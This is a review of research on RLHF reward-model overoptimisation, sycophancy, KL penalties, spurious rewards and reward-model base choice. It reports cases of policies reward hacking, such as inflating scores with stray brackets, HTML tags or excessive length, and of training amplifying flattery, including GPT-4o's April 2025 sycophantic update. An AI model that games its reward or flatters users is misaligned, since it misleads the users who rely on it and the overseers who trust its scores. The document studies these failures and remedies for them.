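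Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gain of β × exp(α/β − 1).

The next table works through the best-of-n law with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
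|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 (peak) |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

In this example, drawing 16 answers gives 90% of the best possible gain. Drawing 147 gives all of it, and drawing more makes the chosen answer worse on average.

For reinforcement learning, α = 1 and β = 0.5 (also invented) would put the peak at d = 2.72, a divergence of 7.4, with a gain of 1.36. The gain falls more slowly after the peak than it does under the best-of-n law. At twice the peak's d, it has dropped by 39%, compared with 100% for best-of-n, whatever the constants.

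The researchers found these laws by fitting curves to data, not by deriving them from theory. They tried several formulas, and the one they kept for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In best-of-n, it grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning therefore needs much more divergence to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, with reinforcement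 learning reaching a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

The second law also gives a rough estimate of how much fresh human comparisons help. If developers split a run into k rounds, retrain the reward model before each one and cover a distance of d/k per round, the total gain rises by β × d × log k. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It fits Anthropic's experience that comparisons of newer policies' answers helped more than the same number of earlier comparisons. Retraining would reduce the losses that β describes but not the constant share of error that selection picks up from the beginning.

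Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the researchers allowed a lot of divergence, the policies often peaked after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, but a plain quadratic in d did about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

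### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores, and that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. They found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

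√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence the policy may use. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, limits the gain.

Their proof uses a simplified world in which each possible answer has a true quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers are relevant to any given prompt. The upper bound is

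gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

and has two parts. The part with K concerns how far the policy can move. A divergence of K gives about as much power as choosing the best of e^K random answers, and the best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. With N = e^K, that is σ√(2K). The part with M concerns what the data can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, then, the policy finds the best of about 2pM answers, however far it is free to move.

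The bound is also nearly achievable. M comparisons are enough to compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers, and so to rank the whole set. Picking the top-ranked relevant answer from that set comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when K and the amount of relevant data are large.

The gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model that Nvidia built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into up to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

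For the 0.6B proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M was not statistically significant for this proxy, but it was for the two larger ones. The experiments therefore clearly show that returns to data diminish very fast, but the evidence that the square root belongs in the formula is weaker. The pattern also held when the team added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser and log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the 0.6B proxy.

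Taken at face value, the law implies that even a large increase in data brings only a small improvement. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(log M) by only 40%. Doubling the 300,000 would raise it by less than 3%.

Based on this law, Aouad and colleagues also recommend stopping at a divergence of around log(pM), because a smaller divergence leaves information in the data unused and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore raises the recommended divergence by only 0.69. For best-of-n, n can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. But nobody can determine p from a real dataset, so practitioners can't use the rule to set an initial limit, only to adjust one that already works when the amount of data changes.

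Three features of the experiments could limit how well this carries over. The team varied M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, while human datasets usually have only a few comparisons per prompt. They used preferences from a model. They also did not train a policy, and instead tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the KL-penalised optimum.

### A gold model is still a model

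In both studies, "gold" means the output of another reward model. Gao and colleagues list this as their main limitation. Their design captures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. People can pick an answer that only appears to do what they asked, and the gold model learns to prefer such answers too.

An example from the study shows that the gold model is an imperfect standard of quality. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. This is reward hacking as the study defines it. But with 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored at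 0.55, higher than the sponge. Averages over many prompts are much smoother, but any bias in the gold model still counts as quality in them.

The proxies in the 2022 study also had the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model, and the researchers note that errors may be correlated between reward models. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the proxy and gold models, which makes shared errors less likely but still involves no human judgement. The curves are therefore good evidence about how optimisation against an imperfect copy goes wrong, but much weaker evidence about the divergence at which people would start to dislike the answers.

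### What exploitation looks like in text

Excessive length is the most familiar symptom of a policy exploiting its reward model. Gao and colleagues mention that in other InstructGPT experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. Correcting for length doesn't solve the wider problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the policy still overoptimised, perhaps even more than before. In their experiments, length explained more of the implied reward in small models than in large ones, which suggests that weaker models rely on the simplest features in the data.

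Policies can also exploit formatting. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems. A language model judge, which was given the correct answer, scored each solution from 1 to 5. Policies learned to inflate their scores by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. One 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the test problems before this training and 1.9% after.

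Other faults are harder to spot because they resemble good writing. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines such biases in preference models, including those involving jargon and vagueness. To isolate vagueness, the researchers have a language model rewrite an answer to mention many aspects of a subject without detail on any, then rewrite it again to be specific. Because the two versions are about the same length, length can't explain why a reward model prefers the vague one.

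People themselves reward flattery, unlike brackets and HTML tags. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), earlier research on human comparisons found that answers matching a user's views were more likely to win. According to the same paper, conditions shared by all raters can bias them in the same direction, so checking whether raters agree won't reveal this bias.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training turns such a bias into behaviour. To a first approximation, the policy becomes more agreeable if the starting policy's agreeable answers have a higher average reward than its other answers. Even a small gap can have a large effect, including when the reward model has learned its labelers' preferences perfectly. As a made-up example, suppose that labelers choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good, which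 is a gap of 0.2 in Bradley–Terry scores, and that half of the reference model's answers are agreeable. At a λ of 0.05, the value Huang and colleagues used, the optimal policy will agree with the user 98% of the time.

ChatGPT went wrong in this way in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using it each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

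The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An earlier note, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Both explanations are the company's own and came within days of the rollback. In the later one, which OpenAI calls an early assessment, it lists several changes that may have contributed, including better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of these changes.

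The checks before release did not stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures. The policy had just learned to optimise for these ratings, so testing with them couldn't reveal that they were misleading.

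### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The usual protection is the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without it for three kinds of reward. They also tried an alternative, gradient regularisation, which penalises the policy for settling where a small change in its weights would change the reward a lot. Their results for 1.5B policies were:

| Reward | Measure | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
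|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | Win rate against reference answers | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Language model as judge | Problems solved | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Automatic answer check | Problems solved | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty helped when the reward came from a model but not when a program checked the answer. With the automatic check, it lowered a 0.5B policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This fits the recent practice of dropping the penalty in reasoning training while keeping some protection when the reward is learned.

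Gao and colleagues had found less benefit. In their experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. But in the newer experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, the penalty raised a 3B policy's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8% even though the reward-model runs were already stopped early. The studies used different algorithms and models, and Gao and colleagues warned that their finding might be sensitive to training settings. It seems that a well-tuned penalty can do more than early stopping, but doesn't always.

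The KL penalty cannot correct the reward model's errors. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows this using the closed-form optimal policy. Under that policy, the odds between two outputs are the reference model's odds times exp(difference in proxy reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two answers, and the reward model wrongly scores the worse one 0.5 higher. With λ = 0.5, the optimal policy prefers the worse answer by 2.7 to 1. Raising λ to 2 reduces this to 1.3 to 1, but no value of λ reverses it. A stronger penalty also weakens every preference the reward model gets right, by the same rule.

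How well the penalty limits the damage depends on how extreme the errors can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the proxy reward into true quality plus an error. In this model, if both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and the error is independent of quality, then relaxing the penalty lets true quality grow without limit. If the error has heavy tails, the policy can obtain an enormous average reward by occasionally giving a vastly overrated answer. Because it behaves normally the rest of the time, its divergence stays close to zero, and its true quality barely improves.

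The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. They searched for the text that one 7B reward model would score highest. A policy that wrote the top-scoring text they found in 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, so the penalty would easily outweigh that gain. But their reassuring result requires errors to be independent of quality, and they think real errors probably aren't. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

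Other remedies change which errors the policy finds, or change the reward itself. Gradient regularisation is based on the idea that exploits tend to be narrow. For example, a few stray brackets can raise the score sharply without improving the answer. It would not help against a broad, smooth error, as a general preference for flattery may be. For that case, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a penalty on agreement, which developers subtract from the reward. The penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the policy as little as possible, in KL terms, but it requires a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

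A more general approach is to treat the reward model as uncertain. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compared two versions. The first maximises reward under the worst plausible reward model. This proved too cautious, with a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO and 1.27 for GRPO. The second compares the policy with the best policy for each plausible reward model and minimises the largest shortfall. In practice, it adds a small bonus for high-scoring answers that the policy rarely writes, and its gold reward reached 1.43.

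## How much does the policy's own pretraining decide the result?

Reward training adjusts probabilities that the policy already has. Since the optimal policy under a KL penalty weights each answer's reference probability by exp(reward/λ), an answer's starting probability matters as well as its reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability, λ = 1 | Optimal probability, λ = 0.5 |
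|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 35.3% | 9.2% |
| B | 20% | 1 | 27.4% | 19.3% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 37.3% | 71.5% |

At λ = 1, the policy still writes A, the worst answer, almost as often as C, the best one, because A started out seven times as likely as C. Halving λ makes the rewards outweigh this initial difference.

If pretraining had given C a probability of 0.01% and A the remaining 79.99%, the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 would write C only 0.24% of the time and B 65% of the time. For C to reach 50%, its reward would have to rise from 2 to about 5, or λ would have to fall to about 0.13. Lowering λ would also magnify the effect of every error in the reward model.

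Sampling makes rare answers even harder to reach, because the policy has to write C before the reward model can score it. In eight attempts, the policy has a 57% chance of writing C at least once if C's probability is 10%, but only a 0.08% chance if it is 0.01%. In a basic policy-gradient update, the average push on an answer is proportional to its probability times its reward minus the policy's average reward. C gets a slightly stronger push than B when C's probability is 10%, but at 0.01%, B's push is about 900 times stronger, so the policy will probably settle on B long before it writes C. In real training, C's chances are a little better, because all prompts share the same weights and rewards for similar answers to other prompts can make C more likely.

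*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic rewards, notes that a policy also cannot learn to use an exploit it is too weak to produce. In one experiment it covers, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Larger policies gain less

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of policy size by optimising policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The 6B policy started with a higher gold score but gained less before its peak, most visibly with best-of-n. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold reward, so the larger policy didn't overoptimise more. The team found similar results with a 3B reward model.

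The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner, and called the result "contrary to intuition". They suggest that if RLHF works like Bayesian inference, with the starting policy as the prior, a larger policy may be a better model of the human demonstrations. It would then start from better answers without being any better at finding the reward model's errors. But they tested only two policy sizes and warn that they may have missed a trend.

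Later evidence supports the smaller gain. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), with the reward model fixed at 32 billion parameters, the average improvement from RLHF fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion. Gains also shrank as the policy grew under a 200-billion-parameter reward model. Larger policies may learn less from the reward model, or they may just have less room to improve.

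The finding that larger policies don't overoptimise sooner is less secure. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), where the reward models reason before judging, an 8B policy reached the highest peak but began to decline after about 130 training steps, while 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of the run. Both results could hold if the 8B policy moved further with each step, because this study tracked overoptimisation against training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues tracked it against divergence.

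### Different families under the same method

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four policies on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness. They used PPO, GRPO and A2C (advantage actor–critic), a relative of PPO without clipping. GPT-5-nano compared each policy's answers with those of its own SFT model, so the win rates measure progress from each starting point and don't rank the policies against one another. With the reward model's raw scores as the reward, the results were:

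| Policy | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Win rate slowly falls while reward rises | Collapse, with win rate down to 40% | Mostly stable |
| Gemma 2 9B | Collapse, with win rate down to zero | Collapse, with win rate down to zero | Mild late decline |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reward hacking, then collapse | Stable | Win rate falls from 68% to 52% |
| Qwen3 4B | Gradual improvement | Stable, with little improvement | Win rate rises to about 84% |

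Only Qwen3 avoided sustained reward hacking under all three algorithms. Learning rates differed between some of the models, but Llama and Qwen3 had the same ones under PPO and trained for the same share of the data, so those settings can't explain why Llama collapsed and Qwen3 didn't. The reward models might explain it, since each policy had one built from its own pretrained model, and the value network started from that reward model. A flaw in the Llama reward model would therefore look the same as a weakness in the Llama policy.

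Fu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 was more stable because its developers had already trained even the base model on reasoning, but they did not test this. The algorithm also matters, since Llama collapsed under PPO but stayed stable under A2C.

Differences between model families can also mislead people who test remedies. Fu and colleagues propose passing the reward through a sigmoid, which keeps it between 0 and 1. This prevented the PPO collapses in Gemma and Llama but made little difference to Qwen3, so a team that tested only Qwen3 might have concluded that the method was useless.

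### Honesty and kindness after training

Model families can also differ in how they balance competing values. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a test of polite speech that psychologists had designed for people. In each scenario, a speaker privately gives someone's cake, poem or presentation one to five stars. The language model chooses which of eight remarks, such as "not amazing", the speaker would make.

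The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much weight a model gives to three aims: conveying accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. They also estimated that balance on a scale from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all information). People asked to be both informative and kind scored 0.36.

The team trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets, using both PPO and DPO. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. In both models, UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that stresses truthfulness and following instructions, increased the weight on information, while Anthropic's human comparisons increased the weight on kindness.

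But with either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen still gave more weight to information and less to appearances than Llama did. The gap narrowed clearly on only one measure, the projected balance. PPO brought it to about 0.7 in all four combinations of model and dataset, while under DPO it ended near 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. The PPO results may have been closer together because all the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM.

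Pretraining may not be the only source of the lasting difference. Both models started from instruction-tuned versions, so their developers' earlier fine-tuning could have contributed. But Murthy and colleagues also gave both models the same supervised fine-tuning before preference training, which may have hidden some of the original gap. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found value differences between Llama and Gemma even in the pretrained models.

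### When random rewards work

The most surprising difference between families comes from training without human feedback. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train policies on mathematics problems with automatic rewards and no learned reward model. Normally a program rewards correct answers, but the team also tried rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, and improved with all of them:

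| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

On Llama and OLMo models, the random, wrong-label and format rewards almost always failed to help, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

Shao and colleagues traced much of Qwen's gain to a habit from pretraining. Before reinforcement learning, 65% of its answers included Python code, and since the model couldn't run the code, it predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%, and accuracy rose with it.

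A simple prompt could have much the same effect. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, presumably because Llama had no such skill.

It is less clear why random rewards should favour any habit, since GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and random rewards therefore push each answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change in one update. With the usual 20% limit, a token at 50% can gain ten percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Likely tokens can therefore gain more, and Qwen's likely tokens often began Python code. When they removed clipping, the consistent gains disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened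 by chance.

Several replies dispute this account. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that the clipping effect is too small to give a policy a useful learning signal, and found that random rewards improved Llama models too. They argue that strong models benefit because few of their answers are wrong, so a random reward rarely reinforces a wrong one.

Memorisation is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this. Rewards other than the one for correct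 answers changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-prompted version of the original model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as random rewards had.

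### The same model at different stages of pretraining

Qwen and Llama differ in architecture as well as training data, so a difference in their results could have many causes. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running the same reinforcement learning on saved versions of one model, OLMo-2 7B, from different points in its pretraining. They generated new arithmetic problems so the model could not have memorised the answers.

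| Point in pretraining | Average gain with correct rewards | Average gain with random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of the main stage (3.9 trillion tokens) | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into the next stage | Large | 26.8 points |

The checkpoint in the last row comes from mid-training, in which developers continue pretraining on a smaller selection of high-quality and task-focused text. Its results with random rewards varied widely between runs. Four of the eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, and these produced most of the average gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This variation may help explain why other researchers disagree about whether random rewards work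 outside the Qwen family.

Mao and colleagues also found that a model's weights affected how much it gained, apart from the quality of the answers it wrote. They trained the last two checkpoints in the table on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. On answers from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On answers from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 and the earlier one 2.9.

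Accuracy before training poorly predicted how accurate a checkpoint could become. Two checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the problems before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

### Does training add abilities or select among them?

One interpretation is that reinforcement learning mostly selects among answers the pretrained model could already write. The closed-form optimum only reweights the reference model's answers, and random rewards contain no information about mathematics for a policy to learn. Shao and colleagues write in the 2026 revision of their paper that gains on Qwen from such rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

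The evidence that reinforcement learning adds abilities comes from training with correct rewards. When Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen for correct answers, its use of code first rose and then fell as it got better at solving problems in words, which they take as a sign of real learning. Accuracy also rose when answers containing Python earned no reward. In the OLMo experiments, correct rewards raised a model's average score from 2.5% to 82%, while random rewards barely helped.

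The view that reinforcement learning selects among existing behaviors is close to the view that it teaches new abilities. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the policy gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the policy will succeed more than a third of the time. This is selection, because the policy could already produce every step, but a user would reasonably say that the model had learned to solve the problem. Pretraining matters so much because a policy that got each step right only 30% of the time would almost never produce a correct solution to reward.

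Selection seems the better description of training on human feedback, because the comparisons carry far less information than the pretraining text. Selection can still change a policy's behavior a great deal. Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT policy to the 175B GPT-3. The smaller model almost certainly contained less knowledge, but it had become much more likely to do what the user asked.

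## Which pretrained model makes the best reward model, and how large should it be?

Developers have trained strong reward models from instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, and no family leads on every test. Within a family, larger models usually do better, but the starting checkpoint and the preference data can matter more than a ninefold increase in size. Size seems to help most during reinforcement learning, where small reward models are easier for a policy to exploit.

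### Testing a reward model on its own

Training a policy against every candidate reward model would be slow and expensive, so developers first test the candidates on answers whose ranking they already know. The most widely used test is RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and the reward model has to give the better one a higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The overall score is the average accuracy in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. About 69% of the reasoning items concern code and the rest mathematics.

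By 2025 the best reward models scored around 95% on the original RewardBench, which left little room to tell them apart. Its prompts also came from existing tests that developers may have trained on or tuned for. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. In five of its six domains, the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

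| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u |
| Mathematics | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that handles a risky request properly |
| Focus | 495 | The answer to the question asked, not to a slightly different one |
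| Ties | 102 | Any right answer over any wrong one |

The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model gets full marks only if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning could train the policy more strongly to say "blue" than to answer correctly.

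Choosing among four answers is much harder than choosing between two. If a reward model picks the better answer from a pair 90% of the time, it will pick the right answer over three equally plausible wrong ones 73% of the time (0.9³) if its mistakes are independent, and up to 90% if they fall on the same prompts. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Neither benchmark involves training a policy, and a high-scoring reward model can still train one badly, especially if the two started from different models.

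### Forty starting models and one dataset

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard started from a Llama 3 model. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether Llama 3 was a good default. They turned 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters into reward models, using the same small set of human comparisons and trying ten learning rates per model. They sorted the models into three size groups and compared each model with the Llama 3 model in its group.

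The best model in each group scored between 3% and 14% higher than Llama on RewardBench. These are relative gains, so a 10% gain would take a score of 80 to 88. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models were consistently ahead. This held for both ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models and models that learned to predict separate ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity. But model sizes within each group span about 3 billion parameters, so some of the gains may come from size rather than family.

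The experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so it would be useful to predict which starting models will make good reward models. Ahrabian and colleagues compared the reward models' scores with the chat models' results on 33 standard tests. Many of the correlations were 0.8 or higher. The strongest single predictor was ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, with examples chosen to mislead language models. But the top five models on any one test overlapped only partly with the top five reward models.

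A formula combining five measurements picked out the best models more reliably, increasing the overlap between predicted and actual shortlists of five to ten models by 18% on average. The measurements were two coding tests, a test of recognising toxic text, a test of following precise instructions, and the number of parameters. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that the tests closely match RewardBench's categories. The formula therefore predicts which models will do well on RewardBench, and a developer who needs a reward model for poetry or medical advice might do better with other predictors.

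### Pretrained or already fine-tuned?

A developer who has chosen a family still has to choose a checkpoint. The Allen Institute published its Tulu 3 model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, after each stage of fine-tuning, which makes a direct comparison possible. Two teams trained reward models from these checkpoints and from Meta's own instruction-tuned version:

| Starting checkpoint | RewardBench (Ahrabian and colleagues) | RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) |
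|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.9 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 84.2 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 after reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 68.7 |
| Meta's instruction-tuned version | 83.2 | 72.8 |

In both studies, every fine-tuned checkpoint beat the pretrained one. On RewardBench, SFT improved scores most on safety (from 64.7 to 84.9) and harder chat (from 53.7 to 70.8). Scores on ordinary chat barely changed, because the pretrained checkpoint already reached 93.9.

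The studies differ on the effect of the later training stages. In the first, DPO and reinforcement learning removed four of the eleven points that SFT had added. The reasoning score dropped from 85.8 to 78.5, slightly below the pretrained checkpoint's score, even though the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that tuning for human preferences slightly damages other abilities. In the second study, the later stages left the average almost unchanged. Factuality and mathematics improved, while safety got worse.

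The amount of preference data may explain the difference. Malik and colleagues used about 350,000 pairs, many times more than the other team, and that much training could make up for what a checkpoint had lost. The two teams also used different tests, and the later stages changed the RewardBench 2 average by only half a point. Starting from a fine-tuned model seems safe, but it is less clear that SFT is the best stage to stop at.

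Models trained to reason at length may be a worse starting point. Wang and colleagues built reward models for Nvidia's pipeline, and one based on Qwen2.5 14B scored 93.2 on RewardBench. One based on the newer Qwen3 14B scored 91.7 with reasoning mode off and 46.4 with it on, which is worse than guessing. They suspect that Qwen3's developers had optimised it more for mathematics and code than for general preferences, and that their own preference data was a poor fit for the reasoning mode. The below-chance score suggests a mismatch of format more than a lack of knowledge, and other developers have since built strong reward models on Qwen3.

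### How much depends on the preference data

Malik and colleagues also trained 120 reward models of their own, varying the starting model, the data and the training settings. They used two collections of preference pairs. The Tulu collection has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. These are the best results for four starting models trained on both collections:

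| Starting model | Average | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B after SFT | 72.2 | 80.8 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 77.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 81.3 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |

(The average also includes instruction following, where all four scored between 36.9 and 44.4.)

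The 7B Qwen model beat both 70B models at mathematics, which fits Qwen's strength in that subject as a chat model. But the domain has only 183 questions, and Qwen's lead over the 70B Llama is only three questions. Its lead over the 8B Llama, about 18 questions, is more convincing. The result also depends on training settings. When trained on the Tulu data alone, the Qwen reward model scored 70.5 at mathematics after one pass and 64.5 after two.

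Qwen's small lead over the 8B Llama on the overall average comes entirely from the Ties domain. Without that domain, Llama would lead 72.1 to 70.4. A developer building a general assistant might reasonably prefer the Llama model, which scored about ten points higher on safety.

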